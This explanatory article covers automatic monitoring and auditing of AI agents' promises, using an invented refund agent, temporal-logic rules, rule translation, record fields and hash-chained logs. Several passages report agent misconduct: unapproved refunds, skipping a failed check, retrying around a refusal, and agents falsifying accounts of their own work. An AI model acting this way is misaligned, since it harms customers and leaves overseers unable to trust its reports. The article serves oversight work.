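# Automatic detection of broken promises by AI agents, and the audit agents that report them

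## What a promise is and what is needed to check one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, receives their results and chooses again until the task ends. Companies use agents to write code, search the web and deal with customers. Many companies also declare how their agent will behave, for example that it will never refund more than a certain sum or that it will use a customer's data for only one purpose. A promise is a public declaration of this kind, made by the agent or its provider. A breach is an act or omission by the agent that contradicts the promise (many papers use the word "violation").

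Detecting breaches automatically means comparing the promise with a record of the agent's actions, without a person reading every record. If the promise is worded precisely enough, it can be turned into a rule that a program, called a checker, applies to the record without using a language model. If the wording needs interpretation, a second language model can act as judge. Either way, the verdict is kept, broken, still pending, or undecidable from the record. An audit agent is a separate component that logs the working agent's actions, runs the comparison, and sends an alert when it detects a possible breach.

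### Tool calls, harness and trace

A language model by itself produces only text. To act on the outside world, it writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format, for instance to refund $60 on order 17. The software around the model, called the harness, passes the call to the payment system and returns the result, which the model reads before it writes the next call. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the harness and the model together. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* uses "harness" more broadly, for the full contract around the model, including the instructions.

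If no refund ever exceeds $100, the model may have followed its instructions, or the harness may have rejected every call for a larger refund. A customer cannot tell which, and the promise holds either way as long as nobody changes the harness.

The trace is the ordered record of the agent's actions and their results in one session. Anthropic also calls it a "transcript" or "trajectory" and includes the model's written reasoning in it. A trace can differ from the state of the world. An agent that books flights may end its session by saying "Your flight has been booked", but a monitor can confirm the booking only by checking the reservation database, because the closing message is just the agent's account of its work.

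### The refund agent

Take an invented online shop whose agent handles refund requests. The shop has published five promises about it:

- P1: The agent obtains approval before every refund, order by order.
- P2: No refund exceeds $100.
- P3: The agent confirms every refund to the customer before the session closes.
- P4: The agent uses customer data only for that customer's request.
- P5: The agent answers at least 95% of requests within an hour.

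One session leaves this trace:

1. approve order 17
2. refund order 17 ($60)
3. refund order 18 ($40)
4. confirm order 17
5. close

The agent calls "approve" to get an approval, "confirm" to send the customer a message, and "close" to end the session. Real tests look much like this. Anthropic's example test for a support agent requires an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation, and also uses a language model to grade whether the agent showed empathy.

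### Promise theory

Mark Burgess, a physicist and computer scientist, proposed promise theory in 2004 with his own software, CFEngine, in mind. CFEngine managed data-centre computers through autonomous agents, while the theories of the day relied on logics of obligation and on control theory, which assumed that agents would obey a central controller. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess (2026) recalls that this produced "unrealistic remote command models" that did not scale beyond simple controllers. His theory rests on one tenet: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." An agent here is any bounded process with its own resources, even a cell or a door handle, so "promise" doesn't imply thought or free will.

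The tenet affects how one should word a promise. The refund agent cannot promise that a supervisor will approve order 18, but it can promise to issue no refund until an approval has arrived. It can promise to send a confirmation, but not that the customer will read it. P5 is harder to word because a quick answer also depends on servers and payment systems that the agent does not control. *Quantitative Promise Theory* (Burgess, 2026) treats such cases as conditional promises. A promise of *b* given *c* is incomplete until the promiser also promises to obtain *c*. If a helper supplies *c*, the promiser still bears direct responsibility by default.

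One difficulty is that the shop published the promises but the software is supposed to keep them. Bergstra and Burgess (2008), in *A static Theory of Promises*, address this by imagining an intelligent agent that promises on behalf of the device, though they leave the details to future work. For example, the coloured bands on a resistor can be read as a promise of 500 ohms to within 5%, even though the resistor cannot think. For detection, it is enough to treat the shop and its software agent as one promiser, but this leaves open who answers for a breach.

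A promise in this theory has a promiser, a promisee and a body, which states both a quality and a quantity (in P2, the size of a refund and the ceiling of $100). It also has a scope, the set of agents that know of it. Burgess describes a promise as "neither a guarantee, nor an obligation", only a declared intention that may turn out to be inaccurate. Bergstra and Burgess argue that obligations make a poor foundation because they reach an agent from many sources and may conflict, and the agent cannot resolve the conflict alone. A promise comes from a single source, which can keep its own promises consistent. The two also doubt that obligation means much for computers, which feel no ethical responsibility. A long tradition in philosophy and law does tie promising to obligation, and Bergstra and Burgess do not deny that promises can create obligations, but they treat the matter as secondary.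 A breach detector does not have to settle this dispute. It has to establish that a refund went out without approval. The shop, its customers or a court can decide whether that was also wrong.

In this theory, whether an agent kept its promise is an assessment that any agent in scope may make, whether it is the promiser, the promisee or a third party. Burgess writes agent A's assessment of promise π as α<sub>A</sub>(π), with the subscript as a reminder that A relies on its own information and clock. The customer behind order 18 sees $40 arrive without a message, while the shop's accountant sees a payment with no approval attached. An observer who checks only at intervals will miss anything that changes faster than that.

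Bergstra and Burgess therefore define "kept" relative to an observer, and "kept in absolute terms" as kept according to everyone in scope. They define "broken" more strictly. The promiser must have failed to keep the promise so far from every reasonable point of view, and it must be certain that this will not change. A promise is thus not broken while reasonable observers disagree about whether it has been kept, or while the promiser might still keep it.

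The theory is subjective, which limits what automatic verdicts can claim but doesn't rule them out. A checker is one observer with one record and a method fixed in advance, and its verdict convinces others only as far as they accept the record and the method. Bergstra and Burgess call assessment "more generic and less quantitative than a verification", so a checker does something narrower than the theory allows. The theory is most useful as a reminder to name the observer, and it gives little help with writing the rule.

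### Social commitments

Research on multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs deal with one another, offers a concept closer to a contract. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, gave an early full formulation of the social commitment. The usual notation, as in Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, is

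C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

and it means that the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. The antecedent is the condition and the consequent the promised result. Unlike a promise in Burgess's sense, a commitment carries normative force, as Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019) state explicitly. It also belongs to an organisation that can enforce it. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, gives the example of a seller on eBay who owes the buyer a shipment and whom eBay might penalise for not sending it.

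A commitment becomes "detached" when its antecedent comes true and "discharged" when its consequent does. If it is detached and never discharged, the debtor has violated it. P3 fits this scheme well because the antecedent is a refund on some order, and the consequent is a confirmation of that order before the close. P1 fits less well because Singh doesn't assume the two events happen in any particular sequence, so an approval that arrived a week after the refund would still discharge a commitment to obtain approval. The consequent itself has to include the word "before", which can be expressed in temporal formulas, a notation for the sequence of events.

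A commitment also exists independently of what anyone believes or wants. Singh's example is an airline that sells 120 tickets for 100 seats. The airline has committed itself to every ticket holder, although it cannot have the goal of seating them all. A monitor can therefore find a violation without establishing what the debtor intended. This is useful with language models, because their written reasoning is at best indirect evidence of intention. However, the monitor does need to know whether a creditor has released the debtor or the debtor has delegated the commitment to someone else. If the customer of order 18 had waived the confirmation by telephone, a monitor that saw only the trace would wrongly report a breach.

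The commitment is the more practical of the two concepts for automatic checking, because it requires whoever writes the rule to state who owes what to whom and under what condition.

### What the trace settles

The agent broke P1 at the third action, when it refunded order 18. The only approval in the trace is for order 17. A carelessly written rule that required only an earlier approval, for any order, would not have detected this violation.

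The agent also broke P3 for order 18, but only at the close. After the fourth action, a confirmation could still have followed, so the verdict was "still pending". The agent kept P2, since $60 and $40 are both under the ceiling.

The trace is not enough to check P4. It records no use of customer data, and even a fuller trace that listed every database query would show which data the agent fetched but not what it used them for. More traces of the same kind would not help. The trace is also not enough to check P5, which concerns a share of many requests, because it covers a single session and has no timestamps. In principle, anyone with a timestamped record of every request could compute the percentage.

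These verdicts assume that the trace is complete. If the agent sent the second confirmation through a channel the harness does not log, the verdict on P3 is wrong.

### Blocking, detecting and auditing

The word "monitoring" often covers activities that happen at different times and achieve different things. One of these, blocking, happens before the action. When the harness receives the call to refund order 18 and finds no approval, it does not pass the call on. No refund takes place, so the agent has not broken P1, but the attempt still belongs in the log. Singh calls forcing correct behaviour "regimentation" and remarks that it generally removes the need to model commitments. It requires one party to control the software, which is true of the shop and its own agent but seldom of two companies whose agents trade with each other.

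Detection takes place while the agent works. A monitor that reads each action as it happens can send an alert on P1 right after the third action. The $40 is gone, but somebody can still stop the session or have the missing confirmation sent before the close. Some methods try to send an alert before a failure is final. Pereira and colleagues count the steps that contribute nothing to the promised goal. When the count passes a threshold, they infer that the debtor has abandoned its commitment. Their example is a delivery truck that drives away from its destination. They assume that the observer sees every action.

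An audit takes place after the agent has acted and works from the stored record. *Auditable Agents* (2026) divides what an auditor needs into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether compliance is decidable, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Context matters because a refund that looks correct in isolation may be a second attempt that got around a refusal, and without the surrounding steps the auditor cannot tell it from a legitimate refund. The audit comes late, but the auditor has hindsight and can compare many sessions, which P5 requires.

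Burgess makes a related comparison with human societies, where security services prevent infractions, police identify and stop them, and courts impose sanctions. (An audit only supplies the grounds for a sanction.) He holds that prevention is always preferable because damage is hard to undo, but concedes that protection costs money in advance. His preference is sound for the refund agent where prevention is possible. The harness can block breaches of P1 and P2, and it can keep a session open while a confirmation is missing. But there is no single call it could block to prevent a breach of P5, and blocking a breach of P4 would require knowing what the agent will do with the data.

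### Counting the errors

Three measures describe a monitor's mistakes. Recall is the share of real breaches that the monitor detects. Precision is the share of its alerts that concern real breaches. The false-alarm rate is the share of breach-free runs that it flags. In a hypothetical example, a monitor for P1 watches 1,000 sessions, each with at most one breach, and a careful review by hand later finds a breach in 20 of them.

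| | Breach | No breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is 18/20, or 90%, and the false-alarm rate is 49/980, or 5%, but precision is only 18/67, or about 27%, so nearly three in four alerts are false. Precision is low because sessions without a breach are so much more common that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the sessions with one. On a test set in which half of the 1,000 sessions contain a breach, the same monitor would produce 450 correct alerts and 25 false ones, a precision of about 95%. A precision figure therefore means little without knowing how common breaches were in the sessions used to measure it.

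Recall also depends on whether breaches or sessions are counted. The refund trace contains two breaches in one session, so the developer of a monitor that checks only P1 could report a recall of 50% by counting breaches or 100% by counting sessions. If a session contains a breach and the monitor returns "undecidable" without an alert, that breach counts as missed. Leaving such sessions out of the calculation raises the reported recall without detecting any more breaches.

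All three measures also require somebody who knows the right answer. For P1, the shop can look up its approvals. For P4, reviewers have to judge what the agent used the data for, and they may disagree. If they do, the measured recall describes how well the monitor agrees with one reviewer.

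## Writing a promise as a rule that a machine can check

A program can check a promise only if the wording needs no interpretation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) proposes that providers put money behind their promises and pay it out when an agent breaks one, a scheme that needs verdicts that are hard to dispute. The paper divides policies into objective ones, which a formal rule can settle, such as "Never send money to account 183509", and subjective ones, which need interpretation, such as "Never send money to people I don't like".

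Whether a promise is objective or subjective depends partly on what the harness records. In one test run, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to the user's wife and typed her address into the request. The rule flagged the email because the address was missing from the structured list of permitted recipients. A promise to write only to people the user has named is therefore subjective for a program that receives only that list and the tool call. If the harness made users enter recipients in a form, the same promise would be objective.

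For the refund agent, P2 (no refund above $100) is objective as worded. P1 and P3 are objective because approvals and confirmations appear in the trace as tool calls. P4 remains subjective because "for that customer's request" describes a purpose. P5 is objective, but no rule about a single trace can express it.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports that fixed checks could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks, usually by simple means such as validating a call's arguments. Companies' promises to customers may well be vaguer than requirements written for a benchmark.

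### A test with parameters

Hua and colleagues write a rule as φ(T; θ), where φ is a test, T the trace and θ the parameters. For P2, the test is "no call of this tool has an argument above this limit", and the parameters are the refund tool, its amount field and $100. A bank could use the same test for transfers by changing the parameters. The five tests they implemented cover destructive actions without permission, actions outside a permitted scope, payments, data sent to unlisted recipients, and limits on counts or totals. The tests are deterministic, so a customer and a shop that check the same trace with the same parameters get the same verdict.

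Whoever writes the test has to settle questions that the promise leaves open. For example, an agent that owes a customer $150 could pay two refunds of $75. A rule that checks each refund separately would allow both, but a rule that checks the total per order would flag the second. The wording of P2 supports the first rule, though customers may understand the promise differently.

### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

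P2 concerns one call at a time, but P1 and P3 depend on the order of events. The usual notation for order is linear temporal logic, which according to Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, dominates the literature on specifying agents' behaviour. It adds a few operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →). At any point in a trace:

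- "always A" means that A holds now and at every later action;
- "eventually A" means that A holds now or at some later action;
- "A until B" means that B holds now or at some later action, and A holds at every action before that.

Papers abbreviate these operators as G, F and U, or use □ and ◇ for "always" and "eventually". The classical logic describes infinite sequences. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a company that must eventually pay every valid invoice, whether at once or months later. On an infinite sequence, nobody could ever declare that promise broken. Agent sessions end, so *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a version of the logic for finite traces, in which "eventually" means before the trace ends. Its system, ContrAgent, checks tool calls against such formulas.

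P2 then becomes

always (refund → amount ≤ $100)

and P3 becomes, for every order x,

always (refund(x) → eventually confirm(x)).

On the example trace, this formula fails for order 18 only when the trace ends. If the harness kept recording after the close, it would also accept a confirmation sent too late. A more faithful version is

always (refund(x) → ((not close) until confirm(x))),

which becomes false at the close itself.

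For P1, a formula that Xiao and colleagues give for refunds after a policy check can serve as a model:

((not refund) until approve) or always (not refund).

The part after "or" covers sessions without any refund. "Until" alone would fail them, because it requires an approval to arrive at some point.

A formula can be exact and still contain a vague term. One customer-service rule in Alamdari and colleagues requires the agent to greet the customer warmly before any further conversation. Temporal logic can express the ordering precisely, but it doesn't define "warmly", so something still has to decide whether a greeting was warm. The component that decides this, which they call a labelling function, can be a language model.

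### Tying the approval to the order

The formula just given for P1 accepts an approval for any order, so the approval for order 17 lets the refund on order 18 through. The rule has to name the order, so that for every order x

((not refund(x)) until approve(x)) or always (not refund(x)).

For order 18, this formula becomes false at the third action.

Standard temporal logic has no variable for an order number, so a program has to make one copy of the formula per order or store the number when an approval arrives. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, build the link into their rule language instead. VIGIL enforces the written instructions that accompany "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that users add to an agent. Its language offers six ready-made forms, including absence (which suits P2), precedence (P1) and response (P3), and a variable x can tie two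 steps to the same value:

precedence (refund with order = x, approve with order = x).

The main example comes from a driving-perception task. The agent validated its final output, as one rule required, but had computed that output from an unvalidated camera-motion estimate. Only a rule tied to the estimate itself exposed the omission.

Matching approvals to refunds by order number may still be too loose. After one approval for order 17, an agent could refund that order twice, or refund $90 on an approval for $60, and the formula would still hold. Hua and colleagues require an approval to match the session, the action's identifier, the tool and its inputs, so it covers exactly one call. P1 requires approval "before every refund", which favours this stricter reading. The outcome of the approval request matters too. In a Databricks skill bundle that Li and colleagues tested, the agent was supposed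 to stop if a command-line program was missing or outdated. The agent checked the version, got a non-matching result and carried on. A rule that required only a preceding check would have passed that run. Similarly, a version of P1 that required only an approval request would pass a refund that the supervisor had refused.

Some rule languages cannot express the order of events. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon Web Services that evaluates each request by itself. Cedar can express P2 directly, but it can express P1 only if other software stores the approvals and supplies them with the request. Evaluating each request by itself is enough for many policies. In *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces agent policies at the operating-system level, 28% of 607 policies used an "after"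 or "since" condition.

### Assumptions and guarantees

An agent can keep some promises only if someone else does their part. Suppose the shop also promises that the agent will settle every refund request, by paying or refusing, before the session closes. Because of P1, the agent cannot pay without an approval, so if the approval service is down, the agent has to leave requests open.

Xiao and colleagues write such a promise as an assume-guarantee contract, an idea they take from engineering. The assumption is a formula about the environment, meaning tool results, user input and permissions. The guarantee is a formula about what the agent must do. A session satisfies the contract if

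assumption → guarantee

is true. In the example, the assumption is

always not (approve returns "unavailable")

and the guarantee is, for every order x,

always (request(x) → eventually settle(x)).

The checker evaluates the assumption and the guarantee separately, so its report can show which one failed. If the service answered every call and the agent closed the session with a request still open, the agent broke its guarantee. If an approval call returned "unavailable", the assumption failed, and the report attributes the failure to the service. The customer's request belongs in the guarantee because it triggers an obligation during the session.

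P1 should not have the same assumption. If it did, a single "unavailable" would excuse every unapproved refund in the session, even though the agent could have kept P1 by paying nothing. The refund example in Xiao and colleagues avoids this by using "true" as its assumption, which cannot fail. Promises to refrain from something seldom need an assumption, while promises to do something often do.

Customers should also read the assumptions, since a provider could excuse almost anything with a broad enough one. ContrAgent tests whether an assumption can ever be true, so it catches impossible conditions but doesn't catch those that merely suit the provider. In this example, the approval service belongs to the shop. The report helps the shop's engineers find the fault, but a customer who never got a refund has little reason to care which of the shop's programs failed.

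### From sentence to formula

Companies publish their promises in ordinary language, and researchers increasingly use language models to translate them into rules. ContrAgent divides the translation into steps. For P2, a model first turns the sentence into a formula with placeholders, "always (A → B)". An ordinary program then replaces A and B with tests from a fixed vocabulary, such as "this tool is called" and "this argument is at most c", so the model cannot invent a test that the checker is unable to run. Finally, the system translates the formula back into English for a person to review.

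This approach leaves out some rules. For three customer-service policies, Xiao and colleagues kept the 37 rules that could be checked from tool names, arguments and call order alone, and omitted those that needed facts from the database. They used libraries that people had inspected, and they leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

In VIGIL, a program collects every action, argument name and value in the run's trace, and a model drafts rules using only those terms. The program then validates each draft and reports any clause it cannot ground in the trace as unsupported. If the agent never asked for approval, "approve" does not appear in the trace. VIGIL's definitions treat a missing term as matching nothing, so under P1 any refund that needs an earlier approval still counts as a breach. A greater concern than missing terms is that VIGIL translates the policy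 again for each run, so the same promise could turn into different rules in two sessions unless the operator stores the translation. Li and colleagues suggest storing it to save time, but fairness is also a reason to do so when the promise is public.

One of VIGIL's errors is typical of translation by a model. A specification restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the generated rule left out the word "bulk" and flagged an agent that had harmlessly rescheduled a single event. No syntax check could have found the mistake, because the rule was valid and ran without errors.

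Li and colleagues also tested VIGIL without the structured intermediate form that sits between the English text and the final rule. The model still produced rules that ran, but more of them were broad bans on a single action, which miss actions taken in the wrong order and flag harmless calls. On 152 labelled runs, recall fell from 95.8% to 90.3% and precision from 89.6% to 86.7%. These drops amount to four more missed runs and two more false alarms, so the intermediate form plausibly helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

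Another error is reversing a condition. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports good accuracy overall, but for one requirement the models often wrote "if … then" in the wrong direction. The same error in P3 would give "always (confirm(x) → eventually refund(x))". On the example trace, that rule would flag order 17, which the agent handled correctly, and pass order 18.

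### How faithful the translations are

Evaluating a translation method requires two figures, the share of its formulas that are well formed and the share that have the intended meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *LTLGuard* (2026) report both for temporal logic, and *Beyond Compilation* (2026) does so for mathematical statements translated into the proof language Lean.

| | Well formed | Right meaning |
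|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard*, with the small model Mistral-7B | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| *Beyond Compilation* | 87.2% | 57.7% |

Software can enforce correct syntax, for example by returning error messages to the model until the formula compiles, but it is much less effective at ensuring the formula has the right meaning. With all of LTLGuard's aids, the share of Mistral-7B's formulas with correct syntax rose from 10.0% to 92.8%, while the share with the correct meaning rose only from 7.1% to 38.5%.

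Larger models do better at translating English into logical formulas. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,475 randomly generated formulas, each put into English in four ways. The models had to recover the formula from the English, and an answer counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original. With examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 69% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 67%. Accuracy fell as formulas grew longer and more deeply nested. Success rates rose by about ten percentage points after people corrected faulty paraphrases, so the English wording caused some of the errors.

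Promises such as P1 to P3 are far simpler than many of those random formulas. On academic benchmarks with short, regular formulas, *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports 94.5% to 96.7% exact matches, which is probably closer to what the refund shop could expect for the logic of its rules. However, both benchmarks replace real actions with placeholders, so neither tests whether a model picks the right tool or keeps a qualifier like "bulk".

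There is less evidence on actual agent policies. A model translated all 607 policies in *ActPlane* into rules that compiled within two attempts, but compiling only shows that a rule has valid form. To check the rules' meaning, two model-based agents cross-checked them and people reviewed a random 100. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. They also give the lowest grade of certainty to seven of the nine main claims in their review, because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

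Work by Mondl and colleagues illustrates why rules that cover more of a policy aren't necessarily faithful to it. They used an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records, 23 rules of which another group had coded by hand. In their pipeline, one model writes Cedar rules, a program rejects those with syntax errors, contradictions or conditions that can never apply, and a second model compares the rest with the policy text. The resulting rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-written ones. But on non-adversarial tasks, they blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Either the agents broke the policy nearly every time or the rules are stricter than the policy, and the block rate doesn't show which.

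A better check works in both directions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that splits a policy into numbered requirements and links each to its rules, which exposes requirements without a rule and rules without a requirement. A model that has not seen the original text then puts each rule back into English for comparison. Hiding the text is sensible, since a model that knows what the rule should mean may read the meaning into it. (AudAgent, a tool for privacy policies, has several models vote on the translation instead.)

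Back-translation can give wrong results when a model makes the comparison. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) manually checked mathematical translations that a model had judged this way and found 67% correct, far fewer than the model had accepted. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a model's judgements agreed with people's in 91.5% of audited cases. A company with only a few promises can avoid the problem by having a person read every rule and test it on short traces with known verdicts.

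### Conflicting rules and defective promises

Rules may each be correct but impossible to keep together. Suppose the shop promises a full refund for damaged goods and a customer reports a broken item worth $150. P2 forbids the refund that this promise requires.

ContrAgent looks for such conflicts before any agent runs. It joins the assumptions and guarantees of all contracts into one formula and uses a solver to check whether any trace could satisfy it. If none can, it lists the minimal sets of contracts that conflict, which become satisfiable when any one contract is removed. It reports a set as a conflict only if the assumptions can all be true together, because otherwise the contracts never apply at the same time.

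This test finds the shop's conflict with P2 only if the rule treats "a customer reports a damaged $150 item" as an assumption, because no trace can then satisfy the assumption and both rules. If the report is instead a trigger inside the guarantee, a session without damaged goods satisfies both rules and the solver finds no conflict. The shop would then have to test the case of a damaged $150 item explicitly.

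Li and colleagues found counterexamples in published skills to Bergstra and Burgess's expectation that a single source could keep its own promises consistent. In a Cloudflare bundle, a worked example handled a secret in a way that the bundle's own rule forbade, so an agent that copied it broke the rule. In a fuzzing bundle from the security firm Trail of Bits, the instruction for agents to switch off certain memory limits under a particular test setting was spread over several skills under different names. An NVIDIA workflow set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting GPU jobs after failures. NVIDIA acknowledged the cost problem. By the definition used here, that agent broke no promise, because the document contained none about retries.

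Ambiguous wording also causes false alarms. Hua and colleagues traced 7 of their 22 false alarms to it. One rule required the agent to read a document before sharing it, and flagged a share that the user had explicitly requested. The three language models that labelled the runs did not label this as a violation. The shop can prevent such disputes by writing the exception into the promise before publishing it.

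## Recording what the agent did

A checker can apply a rule only to recorded events. The harness is a good place to record them because the model's tool calls pass through it. Harnesses typically send these calls through one shared piece of code, the dispatch point, so a recorder attached there captures calls to every tool without changing the tools. Hua and colleagues attached such a recorder to two open-source harnesses, Hermes and OpenClaw. This took about 400 lines of harness-specific code for Hermes and 850 for OpenClaw.

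The recorder misses whatever bypasses the dispatch point, such as the work of a second agent that has no recorder. If the agent runs a script, the recorder captures the command but not its effects. An agent's own account is not sufficient evidence, because an agent can have both a motive and the means to falsify it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of an incident at OpenAI, documents this.

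### What a record contains

A good record of the third action in the example trace, the refund on order 18, could read:

- tool: refund
- arguments: order 18, $40
- result: paid
- approval: none
- time: 5 October, 14:02:11
- responsible component: refund agent, version 3, acting for customer 2206

P1 requires the order number and the approval, P2 requires the amount, and P5 requires the time. The result of the call also matters, because a call that the payment system rejected is not a refund.

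*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses eight fields. It records the call the model proposed separately from the command that ran, so an auditor can see whether the harness changed anything in between. It also records which policy checks the call went through, which documents the agent had read, which versions of the code were running and which other agent, if any, delegated the task. Anthropic's definition of a transcript includes the model's written reasoning, but *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns and some model providers may forbid customers to store it.

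Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the policy check that belonged to it. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a lookup by field returned only the relevant one. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of their system, since they tested it against plain text logging and not a mature audit product.

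The approval field needs the most care. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment, including the recipient and the attachment itself. The agent's chat window logs that a user clicked "confirm", but the server that issues approvals has none for that email. The click does not satisfy the policy, because it shows only that something happened in the agent's own interface. For P1, the shop should therefore take the approval, with its order and amount, from the supervisor's system rather than rely on the agent's note that somebody agreed.

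The idea of logging an action together with its justification predates language models. *An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2005) defines a logged action as having three parts: the action, the conditions that held at the time, and the obligations attached to it. The log entry for a proper refund would then include the approval as a condition and the later confirmation as an obligation.

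Storage is rarely an obstacle. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that at 512 bytes per record, a run with a thousand records takes up half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day take up half a terabyte. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

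### Five conditions, and what a missing field does

*Auditable Agents* turns its five questions for an auditor into five conditions that a record has to meet.

| Condition | What the record must provide | A failure at the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Relevant actions, with enough detail to reconstruct them | The log shows a refund but no amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | The phases around an action, such as refusals and retries | The log omits that a supervisor first refused |
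| Policy checkability | Every field that a rule needs | The approval has no order number |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain from the acting component back to whoever started the task | The log names the payment tool but not the agent that called it |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against unnoticed changes | An employee can edit an amount in the database |

The paper measures the first condition in two ways, because a log can list every action and still be useless. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the log keeps for those actions. A log that records only "refund called" each time has full coverage but almost no fidelity. The paper calls all five conditions necessary for a defensible audit but gives no guidance on what scores are sufficient. A checker can find a breach of P1 without the chain of responsibility,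 though the shop needs the chain to find the fault.

The paper's proposition for the third condition is that a rule is undecidable if a field it needs is missing from the records of every step that could supply it, however many other events the log contains. The proof is brief because the paper defines a rule as decidable only if the records together supply every field the rule needs.

Suppose the shop's harness logs approvals without order numbers, and a session contains two approvals followed by refunds on orders 17 and 18. The supervisor may have approved orders 17 and 18, in which case the agent kept P1, or orders 17 and 19, in which case it broke P1. The log looks the same in both cases. The refund records include order numbers, but they don't show which orders the supervisor approved. Zhao and colleagues prove in general that if the same records could occur whether a claim is true or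 false, a method that never gives a wrong verdict has to answer "undecidable".

The original example trace is different, because it has one approval and two refunds. If the log is complete and an approval covers only one order, the agent issued at least one refund without approval and so broke P1, even though nobody can tell on which order. The proposition would still return "undecidable", because its definition of decidability requires every field. A checker that stops at the first missing field will therefore miss some breaches that counting approvals and refunds would reveal.

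Later analysis can't recover a field that left no trace, and the shop shouldn't treat the gap as proof of a breach. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which the approval log for the relevant hour is lost, so an email can't be matched to an approval. Calling the email a violation would be an error, because it may have been approved. They recommend reporting the lost log as a separate finding.

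### Protecting the log against changes

*Auditable Agents* grades log protection on four levels. At the lowest, "none", anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. A hash-chained log links its entries mathematically, so changing one invalidates those after it. A signed log has a digital signature that lets outsiders check the entries without relying on the original system.

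A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the current record and on the previous fingerprint. A toy version is simple enough to calculate by hand. Write each record as its order number followed by a two-digit amount, so that the first three actions of the example become 1700 (the approval, with no amount), 1760 and 1840. To get the next fingerprint, multiply the previous one by 7, add the record's number and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from the fixed value 1:

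- record 1: 7 × 1 + 1700 = 1707, remainder 710
- record 2: 7 × 710 + 1760 = 6730, remainder 748
- record 3: 7 × 748 + 1840 = 7076, remainder 97

Now suppose the customer complains that $60 was too little, and someone at the shop changes the second record to $90. The record's number becomes 1790.

| Record | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. approve order 17 | 710 | 710 |
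| 2. refund order 17 | 748 | 778 |
| 3. refund order 18 | 97 | 307 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds the first mismatch at record 2. If the editor also replaces 748 with 778, the mismatch moves to record 3, although nobody changed that refund. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built a log that works this way, with a fixed starting value and a program that reports the first mismatch. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Finding them is easy with the toy function, where a $57 refund on order 27 also gives 748.

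Someone who edits the record and recalculates every later fingerprint leaves a chain with no mismatches. Only someone who kept the original final fingerprint, 97, outside the shop's control can detect the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, therefore lets operators deposit the latest fingerprint in outside storage. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which guards robots controlled by a language model, signs the latest fingerprint or deposits it with a separate trusted service. The longer the interval between deposits, the more recent history an attacker could remove without immediate detection.

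Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections on a log of 10,000 synthetic events, which they altered at ten positions. A simple chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last event because each record stored only the hash of the one before, so no record held the last event's hash. Adding a common hash for each batch of 100 events exposed all the edits and deletions. They could detect a complete alternative history only by comparing it with hashes they had published on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite.

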